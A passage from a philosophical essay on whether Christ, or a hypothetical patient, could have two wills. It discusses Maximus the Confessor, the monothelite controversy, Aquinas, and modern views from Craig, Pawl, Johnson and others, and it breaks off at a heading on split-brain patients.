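- A compound does not have the same name as its parts, so a compound of two wills would not be a will.
- The Father's will is not a compound, so the Son would differ from the Father in will.

The third reason is weak, since bronze is a compound of two metals and is itself a metal. The fourth works only for someone who already accepts the doctrine of the Trinity. The second is more persuasive, because anyone who thinks that wills can merge but that mortality and immortality can't should be able to explain the difference. Pyrrhus might have answered that mortality and immortality contradict each other, while two powers of choosing do not.

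The first reason assumes that powers can't combine, but two powers can at least work together. A potter who shapes a bowl by sight and touch might say that she judges its shape by a single skill. But if she lost her sight, she would still have her sense of touch, so they are still two powers. Anyone who says that Christ has one will merely because his two wills work together in this way has conceded that he has two.

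Maximus's more general argument against a single will is that nobody can say what kind of will it would be. If it were natural to Christ as a whole, he would have the nature of neither his Father nor his mother. If it were purely divine, the will that created the universe would also be a will to eat and drink. A purely human will could not work miracles, and two different natures could not have one natural will in common. The last possibility is a will that belongs to Christ as an individual person, which Maximus thinks would set Christ against the Father.

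### A will without deliberation

Maximus calls a will of this last kind *gnomic*, from the Greek *gnōmē*, a word for which he claimed to have found twenty-eight meanings in the Bible and earlier Christian writers. Blowers's *Maximus the Confessor and John of Damascus on Gnomic Will* sets out the stages by which both men thought willing leads to action. A person wishes for something, inquires into it, deliberates and judges how best to get it. She then inclines towards what she judged best, chooses it and acts. *Gnōmē* in the narrow sense is the inclination that comes before the choice. It belongs to the individual, and in people as they now are it is often uncertain or misdirected.

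Maximus at first thought that Christ had such an inclination. In his commentary on the Lord's Prayer he describes it as free of all wavering, even at the prospect of the cross. He changed his mind in the 640s, during the controversy. His main reason, in Hovorun's translation, was that people deliberate only about what is doubtful, so a Christ who deliberated would be ignorant and unsure, and therefore merely a man. Some defenders of one will had apparently offered to accept two natural wills if a single gnomic will controlled them. Maximus rejected this too, asking how a will could come from another will.

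Blowers accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it has a drawback. The freedom people actually have involves doubt, effort and changes of mind. Gregory of Nazianzus had argued that Christ could heal only what he had taken on, so it is unclear how he could heal people's wavering wills without having a wavering will himself. Blowers also asks whether a man who never wavers can really be afraid to die, as Christ seems to be in Gethsemane. Raymund Schwager considers this the tragic flaw in Maximus's account of salvation. Lars Thunberg considers the problem less serious, because the perfect *gnōmē* of Maximus's early works is much like the natural human will of his later ones.

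Blowers hoped to find a solution in John of Damascus but did not. John denies that Christ deliberates, because Christ already knows everything, but elsewhere writes that Christ's two wills have one *gnōmē*. Blowers takes this to mean only that the two wills have the same object.

A being can have a will without deliberating. A woman who sees a child step into the road may pull him back at once. She acts for a reason, though she has weighed nothing. Maximus's Christ can likewise choose as a man to accept death because it will save others. It is harder for Maximus's account to meet the condition that each will should have its own judgements about what is worth doing. He says that the divine nature always forms and moves Christ's human will, which leaves it unclear how much the human will contributes. Whether it could ever disagree is a further question.

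### What the defenders of one will meant

Sergius, the patriarch of Constantinople who wrote the *Ecthesis* for Heraclius, worried in a letter to Pope Honorius that speaking of two wills implies that the Son of God wanted to suffer for humanity while his human nature resisted. This would introduce two agents. He held that a single subject can't have two contrary wills at the same time and in the same respect. Plato used nearly the same principle to argue that the soul has parts, but Sergius used it to deny that Christ has two wills.

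François-Marie Léthel, a scholar of Maximus, answers that Sergius confused the power of willing with what someone wills by it. Two volitions about the same matter at the same moment would have to conflict, but two powers of willing need not. This reasoning seems right. Price (2016), in *Monotheletism*, explains how the confusion could arise. Where the gospels report that Christ and his Father want the same thing, readers took this to refer to the one will of the Trinity. They saw Christ's human will only where it differed from God's, above all in Gethsemane. Even the dyothelites' favourite quotations prove his human will by showing it opposed to the divine one.

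Price argues that "one will" often meant no more than perfect agreement. Bishop Theodosius, who argued the monothelite side against Maximus, granted that Christ's divinity and humanity both had the capacity to will. He refused to say "two" wills only "lest we make him strive against himself". In *Introduction to Maximus the Confessor*, Allen and Neil (2002) report that Maximus then asked the onlookers how many one and one make. Stephen, a disciple of Macarius, told the council that Adam had a divine will before he sinned. He can't have meant that Adam lacked a human will, because Adam would then have had no will to sin with. Constantine of Apamea said that Christ had one will but also a natural human will for things like food, drink and sleep.

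Hovorun is among the scholars who think the monothelites denied that Christ had a human will. On his account, they argued that there is one who wills and therefore one will, which is wholly divine. Anastasius of Sinai, a later opponent, reports that they accepted a human will in Christ but held that it no longer counted as a second will once God had made it divine. An encyclopedia article at CCEL takes a position between these two, saying that the monothelites accepted that Christ's soul wills, but thought it does so only through the divine will, so that its willing is divine willing in human form.

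Price's reading fits Theodosius very well. It is a weaker fit for the monothelites who held that a human will can no longer be counted once God makes it divine, because a power that merely agrees with another can still be counted. Price admits that few monothelite texts survive and doubts that he will convince his opponents.

More surprisingly, Price argues that before Maximus both parties, including the one that won, thought of Christ's human will mainly as an instinctive fear of death, together with hunger, thirst and similar drives. Maximus was the first to say clearly that Christ accepted his death by a rational human will. Price thinks the council did not follow Maximus in this, since the emperor's edict confirming its decrees again describes the human will as shrinking from death and the divine will as eager for it.

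If Price is right, most of those who confessed two wills were describing one power of choosing and one set of appetites, and Aquinas would not count the appetites as a second will. But the bishops also accused their opponents of leaving Christ's flesh, "endowed with a rational soul", without a will. This suggests they meant more than appetite, even if they said little about what the rational will did.

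### What remains without the Christian premises

A reader who isn't a Christian has no reason to accept the arguments from the Trinity or the gospels, or John's argument that Christ had to take on a human will to heal ours because Adam sinned by his will. Such a reader can still accept that people are able to choose because they are human, and that this power differs from the way each person uses it. At most, it follows that if something had two rational natures, it would have a will by virtue of each.

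Even this skips a step, because "the will is natural" can mean two things. It may mean that anything with a rational nature must be able to choose, or that each rational nature supplies its own power to choose. Suppose a hospital requires its surgeons to be able to read and a court requires the same of its magistrates. A woman who is both a surgeon and a magistrate does not need two abilities to read. Similarly, a defender of one will could say that human nature requires Christ to be able to choose, and that he meets this requirement by his divine will.

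Maximus has to answer that human nature requires a particular kind of will, a limited one that can be drawn to food or recoil from death. If the hospital is in Japan and the court is in Greece, the woman needs two abilities, reading Japanese and reading Greek, since she could forget one and keep the other. The divine will, which Maximus believes created the universe, can't also be the limited kind that human nature requires. For someone who accepts his account of God, this is a strong reason to think that Christ has two powers and not one power that meets two requirements.

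The argument that Christ has two wills depends on his two natures being different in kind, because a created power and an uncreated one can't be the same power. The number of natures alone doesn't determine the number of individual wills. Peter and Paul have one nature and two wills, while the Father and the Son have one nature and, according to John, literally one will. Nor would the argument show that a divine person with two human natures, a case Aquinas considers, has two human wills, because one would be enough for him to choose as human beings do.

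## Do two wills make two persons?

If Maximus is right that Christ's limited human will can't be the same power as his unlimited divine will, a critic can reply that Christ would then be two persons. Pyrrhus made this objection by saying that a will implies someone who wills. His version is easy to resist, because a hand also implies someone it belongs to, and one person can have two hands.

A better version starts from how we tell choosers apart. Peter acts on his own judgements about what is worth doing, Paul acts on his, and what Peter knows doesn't guide Paul unless Peter tells him. Suppose the patient had two wills, each with its own judgements, and could choose by either while the other was idle. Except for separate bodies, she would have everything that makes Peter and Paul two choosers. Anyone who still counts her as one chooser has to say what makes her one, and nothing about the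 choosing itself seems to do so. If every chooser who can reason is a person, she would be two persons.

For this reason, several recent Christian philosophers have rejected the doctrine that Christ has two wills. Craig (2008), in *#75 Monotheletism*, finds it almost obvious that the will is a faculty of a person. He infers that a human nature with its own will would be a second person, which is the heresy called Nestorianism. In an interview, *Does Jesus Have One or Two Wills?* (2024), he asks how there could be "two thinking, willing subjects" in Christ but only one person. J. P. Moreland, who co-wrote the textbook that sets out Craig's view, also favours one will, as does DeWeese (2007), in *Two metaphysical models of the Incarnation*.

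Craig accordingly reads the prayer in Gethsemane as Jesus speaking to his Father, not to himself, so the two wills Jesus mentions are his own and his Father's. This seems to give God three wills, one for each person. Maximus thought that three wills would mean three natures, so Craig has to deny that wills belong to natures, even in God.

The theologian John Macquarrie, whom Watts quotes, adds that two wills in one person "would be a pathological condition". But one person can have a pathological condition, so if an illness could give a patient two wills, two wills would not make two persons. P. T. Forsyth made the stronger claim that two wills in one personality are psychologically impossible. Macquarrie also doubts that someone with two wills would be human, since everyone else has one, but an unusual trait, such as a sixth finger on one hand, doesn't stop someone from being human.

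Elsewhere Macquarrie denies that the will is a faculty and calls it "the self in action". On that view, no one could have two wills in the sense of two powers. His objection would then have to be that two selves were active, but that assumes what he needed to show.

### Counting persons by how they reason

The objection also has a secular version. In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane argues that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a point of view. Roughly, someone with this commitment tries to remove contradictions from her beliefs, ranks her aims by importance and acts on the result. Locke distinguished persons from human beings by appealing to consciousness. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, also titled *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane keeps his distinction but bases it on rational relations between thoughts. It follows that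 several human beings could make up one person, and that one human being could contain several persons.

On Rovane's view, the patient who has booked her operation for the time when she promised to meet her son's train is one person if she is committed to resolving such clashes, even if she does it badly. But if each plan belongs to a separate effort to live rationally, and neither effort includes making sense of the other, then this one human being is two persons. They might still influence each other by giving reasons, which *Rationality and persons* treats as characteristic of dealings between persons. A human being could therefore have two independent wills, but only by being two persons.

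Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, adds that rational unity is "always a product of effort and will". But whose effort is it, if there is no person until the effort has begun? She could answer that reasoning can go on in a human being before there is a settled fact about how many persons are doing it. That is plausible for small children, who argue and plan long before they try to make their whole lives consistent.

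A more serious doubt concerns Rovane's definition, which starts from an ethical idea of persons as beings who can engage with one another in a distinctive way. Animalists, who think that persons just are human animals, could accept everything she says about the patient's reasoning and still count one person with two points of view. Elizabeth Schechter also counts agents and persons separately, since she thinks that a split-brain patient is one person but two agents. Rovane gives a good reason to think that two independent wills make two agents, but whether they also make two persons depends on how closely we tie persons to agency.

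### The divine Word in place of a human soul

Craig thinks Christ can have one will without being any less human. Tuggy (2023), in *Craig's Contradictory Christ*, describes his model in three steps:

1. Christ is one person with two complete natures, as the Council of Chalcedon taught.
2. The divine Word, the second person of the Trinity, takes the place of a human soul in Christ. The Word already had all that it takes to be a human self, and he completed a human nature by taking on a body.
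3. During Jesus's life on earth, the divine elements of his mind were mostly below the level of consciousness, so that he could have something like ordinary human experience.

Craig calls the model neo-Apollinarian, after Apollinaris, a fourth-century bishop who denied that Christ had a full human psychology. Craig grants that anyone who is human must have a will, but thinks the will Christ already had is enough. Maximus argues that a human will must be limited. The third step gives Craig a reply, since an unlimited mind that is mostly out of reach might work much like a limited one.

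Tuggy objects that this makes Jesus a liar. In Mark's gospel, Jesus says he does not know the day or hour of his return. If he knew that he had this knowledge in his subconscious, he misled his disciples. In *The Natures, Minds, and Wills of Christ in Christian Philosophy*, Loke replies that the Greek verb translated "know" can mean "be aware", and that a person can know things he is not aware of.

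A more important problem for counting wills arises from Craig's claim that Christ's one faculty of will operates through both natures. When Christ chooses through his human nature, he presumably relies on what he is aware of as a man, and when he chooses through his divine nature, on everything God knows. That gives him two bodies of judgement guiding two sets of choices, which was the reason for suspecting two choosers. Craig can answer that one person makes all of these choices, but defenders of two wills say the same, so his model doesn't explain the unity of Christ any better than theirs does.

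Richard Swinburne offers another one-will view, on which Christ's divine will also came to count as a human will when he became human. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology objects that this view makes little sense of the council of 681's statement that one will follows the other.

Crisp (2021), in *The divine and human will of Christ*, argues against Craig, Moreland and DeWeese, though he admits that they have raised problems that are hard to rebut. He also rejects a qualified defence of their view by Jordan Wessling, who tried to show that theological authority leaves some room for it. Even if Wessling is right, his argument would establish only that Christians are allowed to believe in one will, not that one person can't have two.

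### Having two minds

In Trinities' *Is God becoming man logically impossible?*, the philosopher Timothy Pawl answers a reader who asks whether Christ could have two minds. Pawl would rather say that Christ "has" a mind than that he "is" one. He explains that the councils give Christ two of whatever comes with natures and one of whatever comes with persons. They explicitly say that Christ has two wills.

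If we apply the same wording to wills, a will is something by which a person wills, not another person. This answers Pyrrhus's objection and agrees with Locke's warning that powers are not agents. It does not answer Craig's better objection, because he also thinks that it is the person who wills. He asks how one person could have two wills that work separately, and saying that wills are among the things a person can have two of does not explain how.

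To make the idea easier to imagine, Thomas Morris proposes in *The Logic of God Incarnate* (1986) that Christ had a divine mind and a human mind. He compares this to someone who realizes, while dreaming, that she is dreaming (Biola University, *The Incarnation and the Mind of Christ Part Two*). She has two levels of consciousness but is obviously one person.

The comparison supports two levels of awareness better than it supports two wills. Suppose the patient dreams that she is running away from her surgeon. If she doesn't realise that she is dreaming, the only decision is the dreamed one to run. If she does realise it, she may decide to stop running, or to carry on and see what happens, partly because she knows it is a dream. Either way, she doesn't make two decisions, each on its own grounds.

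Morris also says that the divine mind had full access to the human mind, while the human mind had only as much access to the divine mind as the divine mind allowed. But Christians believe that God knows everyone's thoughts without concluding that God is the person who thinks them. Some further relation must make the human mind Christ's own. Morris makes a second comparison, with cases of multiple personality in which one person seems to have several wills. If that description is right, these cases are examples of what Craig thinks impossible. Johnson (2026), in *The Scylla and Charybdis of Libertarian Christology*, rejects the comparison because Christ's two wills are supposed to be active at the same time.

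A single consciousness that included everything Christ thought and chose, both as God and as man, might supply the missing relation. Jedwab (2011) defends such a unity in *The incarnation and unity of consciousness*. R. T. Mullins argues that it is impossible if Christ has two wills and classical theism is true, and Johnson agrees. Classical theists hold that God is outside time and can't change or suffer. It is hard to see how the experience of being nailed to the cross, which begins and ends, could belong to a consciousness that has no before and after.

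Giving up timelessness would remove that difficulty but not a related one about knowledge. A patient who has read her test results can't still be in suspense about them. Likewise, if a single consciousness includes both all that God knows and the fears of a man in Gethsemane, the man should not be uncertain about anything. Jedwab's defenders might say that a consciousness can have regions, and that something present in one can be absent from another. But the more separate the regions are, the less reason there is to call them one consciousness.

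### A human nature that wills

Crisp favours two wills, assuming that Christ's human nature is a particular thing. Hauser (2020), in *On Being Human and Divine*, calls this view of Christ's nature *concretism*. Concretists usually think that the nature Christ took on was an individual human body and soul, while *abstractists* think it was a property or a set of properties. Concretism makes it easier to see how Christ could have a second will, since a body and soul are all that an ordinary human being needs in order to choose. But for the same reason, his human body and soul look like a second person.

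Some concretists say that the human nature itself does the human thinking and willing. Eleonore Stump and William Hasker suggest that Christ "borrows" properties from his natures, much as an apple is red because its skin is red. Thomas Flint calls the human nature the immediate possessor of such properties and the Son the ultimate one. This helps avoid contradictions. In Gethsemane, Christ's human nature wills that the cup should pass and his divine nature does not, and Christ has both properties as an apple can be red outside and yellow inside.

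On this view, however, Christ's human nature thinks, wills and suffers, yet concretists have to deny that it is a person. Hauser finds that unacceptable. He points out that Stump herself, writing about souls after death, asks how anything with a mind and a will could fail to be somebody.

He adds an example from John's gospel, where Jesus says that his opponents want to kill him, "a man who has spoken the truth to you". If Christ thinks this only because his human nature thinks it, then the nature believes that it is a man, which the concretists consider false. They could say that when the nature thinks "I", it refers to Christ. But then the nature could not think about itself, or at least could not think of itself as "I".

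Brian Leftow defends the concretists with the example of Minus, his name for all of himself except his left hand. Minus isn't a person now, though it is just like the person Leftow would be if he lost the hand. He concludes that something can be just like a person in itself and still not be one. Hauser answers that Minus doesn't think, because Leftow is the only thinker there.

Hauser seems right about Minus, but the example is less like Christ than both men need it to be. Leftow has a hand in addition to Minus, and a hand has no thoughts, so it is natural to say that the whole man thinks with the brain that Minus contains. But Christ has a divine mind in addition to his human nature. If a rope ties Peter to Paul, we can treat the two as a single object with Peter as a part, but Peter still thinks his own thoughts and the pair does not think them. A defender of two wills has to explain why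 Christ's human nature is like Minus and not like Peter.

Pawl's explanation is that the councils used "person" in roughly the sense defined by the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, as an individual substance of a rational nature, rather than in a psychological sense. He adds that nothing counts as a person in this sense if something else sustains it, as the Word sustains Christ's human nature. Hauser replies that neither Boethius nor Aquinas allowed that something could do everything a human being does without being a person.

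Whatever Boethius meant, Pawl's condition has a strange consequence. If the Word stopped sustaining the human nature in this special way and that nature continued to exist, a new person would come into being, even if its thoughts, feelings and desires stayed the same. Pawl accepts that the human nature has the traits we associate with personal life. So Christ would apparently be two persons in the psychological sense, which is the one Craig cares about.

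Pawl can appeal to the council's statement that each nature wills what is proper to it. Hauser grants that the Greek and Latin can mean this, but they can also mean that Christ wills "in respect to each nature". He prefers the second reading because the sentence belongs to a summary, where a new doctrine would be out of place, and because the council's documents elsewhere say that Christ does things in respect to his divinity or his humanity. This is a good argument about the text, and it brings the council closer to John of Damascus. But it can't show that a complete human mind could exist without belonging to a human person.

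Hauser himself holds that only Christ thinks and wills by the human powers, and that he is the same person who wills by the divine power. This avoids positing something that wills but isn't a person, but Hauser can no longer explain away contradictions by saying that one half is true of the human nature and the other of the divine nature. That loss may not matter much for willing, since Christ can will something by one power and not by the other, just as someone can hold a cup with her left hand and not with her right. Knowledge is harder to account for. If Christ knows the hour of his return by his divine intellect, then he knows it, so we need some further sense in which he can be ignorant of it.

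### What could make both wills his?

Pope Leo, whose letter the bishops at Chalcedon approved, observed that Jesus says both "I and the Father are one" and "The Father is greater than I". As Hauser reads him, Leo assumes that "I" refers to the same person each time. This describes well what it would mean for two wills to have one bearer, who should be able to say "I chose that" truly of choices made by either will. But "I" refers to whoever is speaking or thinking, so we have to know how many thinkers there are before we can tell whether it refers to one person or two.

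Johnson holds that the union of Christ's natures is a unity of personal identity, not of consciousness or of the source of action. But he thinks we would have no reason to believe in this identity if the human will could act against the divine. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia reports that the councils called the union ineffable and did not analyse it beyond comparing it to a soul in a body. So if we ask what makes both wills Christ's, the answer is that the same person has both.

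These theologians mean to state a fact, which they accept because of what they believe God has revealed, so they are not quite stipulating how to use a word. Facts about identity may also be basic, with nothing further to explain them. But this kind of answer gives us no way to recognise another person with two wills, and no reply to a critic who concludes from the same two minds that there are two persons.

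More informative answers are available for the patient. Both her wills might depend on one living body, with one heart and one pair of hands that each will controls in turn. We can check this, and it would make her one bearer in the sense of one living thing. But conjoined twins can share much of a body, and we count them as two persons because they have two minds. Her wills might instead be bound by each other's choices, so that she keeps through one will the promises she made through the other. But business partners are also bound by each other's contracts, and they are two people. If her wills also shared their reasons, and those reasons were weighed together, she would clearly be one person, but she would then have only one centre of decision.

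So the relations that leave two wills independent can also hold between two people, and the one relation that clearly makes a single person removes that independence. This does not prove that one person can't have two independent wills, since several of the weaker relations might together be enough to make one person, or personal identity might depend on something else. For example, if the patient is identical to a human animal, as animalism holds, she would be one person who chose by both wills. This answer isn't just a stipulation, because there are arguments for and against animalism that don't involve counting wills. But Christians can't give the same answer about Christ, because they believe he was a person before he had a body.

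## Can two wills of one person disagree or be free of each other?

When Christ prays in Gethsemane, he seems to shrink from death with one will and accept it with another. Maximus the Confessor attributes the acceptance to Christ's human will too, although the obvious reading attributes the shrinking to the human will and the acceptance to the divine will. He also says that a will can't follow and resist at once. These two claims make it harder to see how a man who accepts his death can ask to be spared it.

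The patient's case suggests that a person can decide to do something and still wish to avoid it. After signing the consent form, she would still be delighted to hear that the surgeon had found a pill that would do instead. She still wishes to avoid the operation, and she can tell the surgeon so without going back on her decision to have it.

### Wishing and choosing

Aquinas develops this idea in New Advent's *Question 18. Christ's unity of will*. Christ's human sensory appetite shrinks from pain. His human will, as a simple wish for what is good in itself, turns away from death. The same will, as a power to choose means to an end, accepts death for human salvation. Aquinas says that God did not want Christ's death for its own sake either. So Christ could want what God did not by appetite and simple wish, but by reasoned choice he always willed what God willed.

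On this account, Christ's two wills can disagree in what he wishes but not in what he chooses. The divine will permits even this disagreement, because God let each of Christ's human powers do what is natural to it. In the same way, a parent may let a child complain about her medicine while making sure she takes it.

Aquinas also has to explain how a human will that always agrees with God can do any willing of its own. An objector says that Christ's human nature was an instrument of his divinity, and that whoever uses an instrument moves it by his own will, not by the instrument's. Aquinas answers with his comparison of the axe and the servant. The servant is also an instrument, but he acts by his own will even when he follows his master's orders.

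The comparison with a servant shows that an instrument can have a will, but not that Christ's human will could refuse. A servant can disobey because his master only gives him orders from outside. Aquinas thinks God can move a will from within, and that Christ's human will always moved as the divine will directed, so the servant is more independent than Christ's human will. Aquinas still says that Christ chose freely as a man, because his will was fixed on the good but not on any particular good. He also holds that choosing doesn't require doubt, since God chooses without doubting.

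### The judge and the brigand's relative

An objector argues that wills with contrary objects must themselves be contrary, and that in Gethsemane Christ wanted death with one will and shrank from it with another. Aquinas replies that opposites are contrary only when they are in the same thing and in the same respect, so a man can have a healthy hand and an unhealthy foot without contradiction.

Two wills are contrary only if they are opposed in the same respect, and wanting opposite outcomes of the same event is not enough. A judge wants a brigand hanged for the good of the community, and one of the brigand's relatives wants him spared out of love. Aquinas says their wills are not contrary unless the relative wants to obstruct the public good for the sake of the private one. The brigand's sister, for example, might weep at the sentence and still not want the law set aside. If she bribes the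 gaoler, she is trying to stop what the judge is trying to do, even if she does it out of love. Christ in Gethsemane is like the sister who only weeps, because he wished to live but never rejected the purpose for which he was to die.

Aquinas adds that the opposition must be "in the same will". If someone wants one thing by reason and another by appetite, the two are not contrary unless the appetite changes the rational will or at least holds it back.

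Taken literally, this condition rules out contrariety between two wills by definition. The council's denial that Christ's wills opposed each other would then be true whatever he did, even if he had fled from the garden. The judge and the sister who bribes the gaoler would not have contrary wills either, since each has a separate will. Aquinas may avoid the second result, because he presents his conditions as applying to contrariety "in anyone", meaning within one person. But Christ's two wills are within one person, so the first result remains.

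A looser reading fits the rest of the article better. On this reading, two wills are contrary if the opposition of one changes or obstructs the other. This would explain why Aquinas goes on to argue that none of the wills in Christ impeded or slowed another, which he would not need to do if the definition had already settled the matter. But the looser condition is also too weak. If Christ had chosen as a man to flee, his choice would not have impeded an almighty divine will, so the two wills would still not have been contrary. Aquinas excludes such a choice with a separate claim, that Christ's reasoned choices always agreed with God's.

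Some of his contemporaries apparently saw the difficulty. According to Barnes, William of Auxerre had introduced the requirement that contrary wills be in the same genus or part of the soul. Albert the Great and Bonaventure rejected it and relied instead on the conformity of Christ's wills. That seems the better approach. To find out whether two wills can disagree, we should drop the last condition and ask whether one person could choose to do something with one will and choose not to do it with the other.

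### Johnson's dilemma

Libertarians about free will hold that people sometimes choose freely and that nothing beforehand determines a free choice. Some of them also require that the person could have chosen otherwise. Others require only that she be the ultimate source of her choice. Johnson argues that neither kind of libertarian can give an acceptable account of Christ's freedom as a man:

1. Jesus was a free moral agent as a man, since he resisted temptation and Christians praise his obedience. If libertarianism is true, nothing determined the choices for which they praise him.
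2. Christ has either two wills or one.
3. Suppose he has two, and freedom requires the ability to choose otherwise. Then his human will could go against his divine will, and the man Jesus is not the same person as the divine Word.
4. Suppose he has two, and freedom requires only that he be the ultimate source of his choices. Then his human choices start in his humanity and not in God, so again there are two persons.
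5. Suppose he has one. It is presumably the will that the Word always had, so Christ has no created human will, and his human nature is incomplete.
6. So a libertarian has to divide Christ into two persons or make him less than fully human.

A libertarian might reply to the fourth step that Christ's two wills always agree in fact. Johnson asks why they do. If Christ's knowledge of God's will leaves him no alternative but to agree, God's will determines his human choice. Otherwise, he could disagree, and the third step applies.

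Johnson's earlier paper, *Christ and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2021), used Gethsemane to argue against the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Father had commanded Jesus to lay down his life, so refusing would have been a sin, and his human will could not oppose the divine will. Yet he submitted willingly, and Christians praise him for it. Johnson allowed that Jesus had competing desires, provided that none was sinful and that he acted on the one that agreed with God's will. Johnson left open whether Christ might be the ultimate source of his human choices without being able to choose otherwise, a question he later answered in the fourth step of the dilemma.

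Johnson's own solution is *compatibilism*, the view that a choice can be free even if something beforehand determines it. On his account, the divine will determines everything Christ does as a man, and Christ still does it freely. Because the human will can't diverge from the divine will, he sees no threat of a second person in Christ.

On this solution, Jesus is the same person as the Word because God determines what he does. But if God determines what everybody does, then everybody is the Word. Johnson replies that when he chops wood, his arm and his axe both do exactly what he wants, but only the arm is part of him. He compares ordinary people to the axe and Christ's humanity to the arm.

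The reply avoids the absurd result, but it implies that something other than the Word's control makes the man Jesus the same person as the Word, just as something other than obedience makes an arm part of a body. A libertarian can say that this other thing, whatever it is, is enough. Johnson answers that if your arm moved apart from your intentions, you would dissociate yourself from it. You would probably disown the movement, but you would still see a doctor about the arm because it would still be yours.

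### A will that chooses within limits

The third step assumes that if the divine will does not determine a human choice, the human will must be able to oppose the divine will. Timothy Pawl, whom Johnson quotes, suggests that the divine will could instead set limits and leave several options open within them. In Johnson's illustration, God might will that Jesus preach on the Mount of Olives without willing where he stands or which words he uses. Jesus could then stand anywhere on the mount without opposing God.

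Johnson answers that God's will covers every detail. He cites biblical passages on providence and says that most of the major Christian traditions have read them this way. He also cites Jesus's statement that he can do nothing of his own accord, and the council's statement that Christ's human will had to be moved and yet be subject to the divine will. These may be good reasons for a Christian to think that God leaves nothing open, but they concern how much God decides, not what makes someone one person. The third step therefore needs a premise about providence that has no counterpart in the patient's case. If she had two wills, one of them could easily leave open which pen she used.

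Gethsemane is a harder case for Pawl's suggestion than the sermon is. If God commanded Christ to lay down his life, then refusing was outside the limits. Christ would still have had alternatives in what to say and where to stand, but not in the choice for which Christians praise him most. Pawl can say that Christ was still the source of that choice. According to Schärtl (2021), who reviewed Pawl's book *In Defense of Extended Conciliar Christology*, Pawl holds that freedom consists in being the source of one's actions, but he does not give up alternative possibilities completely. Schärtl compares Christ to people in heaven, who on the Christian view stay free although they will have no occasion to sin.

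Pawl also questions whether a ruling will threatens freedom at all when both wills belong to one person. Kerr's *In Defense of Extended Conciliar Christology*, another review of the book, reports Pawl's point that in the typical cases one person curtails the freedom of another. If a hypnotist makes the patient sign, she has not signed freely, but it is much less clear that she loses any freedom if she makes herself sign. Pawl adds that if wills alone are free, a free will can apparently still conform to another.

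Johnson thinks this misses the question. Suppose a surgeon asks a patient after a spinal operation whether she can feel her legs, and she touches them with her hands and says that she can. Her answer shows only that she has feeling in her hands. Similarly, saying that Christ was free as God doesn't answer whether he was free as a man. Johnson therefore requires that the source of a free action be in the nature by which the person performs it. He adds that a libertarian who puts the source of Christ's human choices in the divine will is saying what compatibilists say.

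Pawl and Johnson seem to be right about different things. Suppose the patient had two wills and used the first to settle what she would choose with the second. She might well be free when she signed, because she alone had settled her choice. But her second will would lack independence at the fourth grade, because the first would determine it. So if one of a person's wills is subordinate to another, that will is less independent, but the person is not obviously less free.

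Pawl's point is weaker for Christ than for the patient, because Christ is supposed to share his divine will with the Father and the Spirit. If that will determines what he chooses as a man, two other persons are also deciding it. Pawl could answer that the three persons share one decision, so the Father adds nothing that could limit the Son's freedom. But we still can't say that only one person is involved.

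### Does unity of person need unity of will?

The third and fourth steps both rest on Johnson's view that unity of subject, action and will is central to being a person. He argues that since Christ's wills can't be one in number, they must be one in what they will. He considers the objection that a person with two wills might be able to will contrary things, and answers that this is counterintuitive. But whether one person could have two opposed wills is the point in dispute, so the intuition needs independent support.

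In one of several comparisons, Johnson likens a person's two wills to two eyes. When both eyes look at one object, the person's vision is unified, but if each eye saw a different object, it would be split. A split view would still be one person's view, just as a chameleon that looks in two directions is still one animal.

In another comparison, he plays a video game and his character represents him. If the character began to do things he didn't want, he would say "That wasn't me." This is convincing because the character has no will, so only the player's choices could explain what it does. If the character could weigh reasons and choose, it would be more like Christ's humanity, but we would be less inclined to call it the player, even if the player controlled every choice it made. The arm has no will either, so neither example can show what we should say about someone who has two wills.

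Johnson also argues from identity. If Jesus is the same person as the Word, then Jesus is how the Word would be if he were human, so we should expect Jesus to act exactly as the Word wills. This inference fails in ordinary cases. The patient under heavy sedation is how she would be if sedated, but she may insist on going home even though she told the nurses beforehand not to let her. Johnson could object that the Word is all-powerful and never makes mistakes, but then the argument depends on what God is like, not on what it takes to be one person.

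He claims that we would have no reason to believe in this identity if the two wills could be opposed. This claim is also weaker than he needs, because something can be true even if we have no reason to believe it. And Christians who accept the councils think they have a reason that doesn't depend on observing how well Christ's wills agree.

Another worry is that Johnson infers how many persons there are from what Christ's human will *could* do, though two wills that could disagree may never do so. This inference can be defended by the principle, which many philosophers hold, that one thing could not have been two. If the morning star is the evening star, for example, they could not have been different planets. So if disagreement would make Jesus and the Word two persons, and disagreement is possible, they are already two. This defence works only if actual disagreement would make them two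 persons, and Johnson has no argument for that independent of his intuition.

The fourth step has the same weakness. Fairbairn (2022), in *Interpreting Conciliar Christology*, argues that the two wills in the council's definition are principles by which the one Son acts, not separate sources of action. As evidence, he cites Chalcedon, where some bishops objected to a sentence in Pope Leo's letter saying that each nature does what is proper to it. They accepted the sentence only after someone read out a similar passage by Cyril of Alexandria, in which the Son is clearly the one who acts.

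Johnson agrees that natures are not agents, so when he says that a choice has its source in Christ's human nature, he should mean that the Son originates it by his human will. If the Son also originates his divine choices, the same agent is the source of both kinds of choice. We need to posit a second agent only if we assume that one agent can't make choices from two independent starting points.

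So the intuition begs the question when Johnson uses it against someone who thinks that a person could have two independent wills. It is more effective against libertarians who already share it, and they may be reasonable to share it, since everyone we know well seems to decide things with one will. Johnson also has a good case that the council agrees with him about Christ. He cites Johannes Grössl, who does not defend compatibilism, for the view that Maximus never meant that Christ's human will could act against the divine one.

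### Which grades each view allows

Aquinas and Johnson both give Christ two distinct wills, but in their accounts only the divine will has the second grade of independence. The Son could will things before he had a human will, whereas his human will never chooses without the divine will moving or determining it. Pawl's suggestion loosens the human will's dependence in matters the divine will leaves open.

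| View of one person's wills | Are they distinct? | Can each choose without the other? | Can they oppose each other? | Is each undetermined by the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquinas | Yes | Only the divine will | In wishes, not choices | Only the divine will |
| Johnson | Yes | Only the divine will | In desires, not choices | Only the divine will |
| Pawl's limits | Yes | Yes, on details left open | Not in choices | The human will only on details left open |
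| One will, as Craig holds | No | No | No | No |
| Two wills without Johnson's intuition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes what a person might have if nothing requires her wills to agree. It does not fit what the council says about Christ, and it needs some other account of what makes both wills hers. It also leaves open what would happen if the patient chose to sign the form by one will and not to sign it by the other. There is only one form and neither will would be almighty, so at least one of her choices would fail. But people often fail to do what they have chosen, and such a failure alone does not make someone two persons.

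## Do split-brain patients or people with dissociative identities have two wills?

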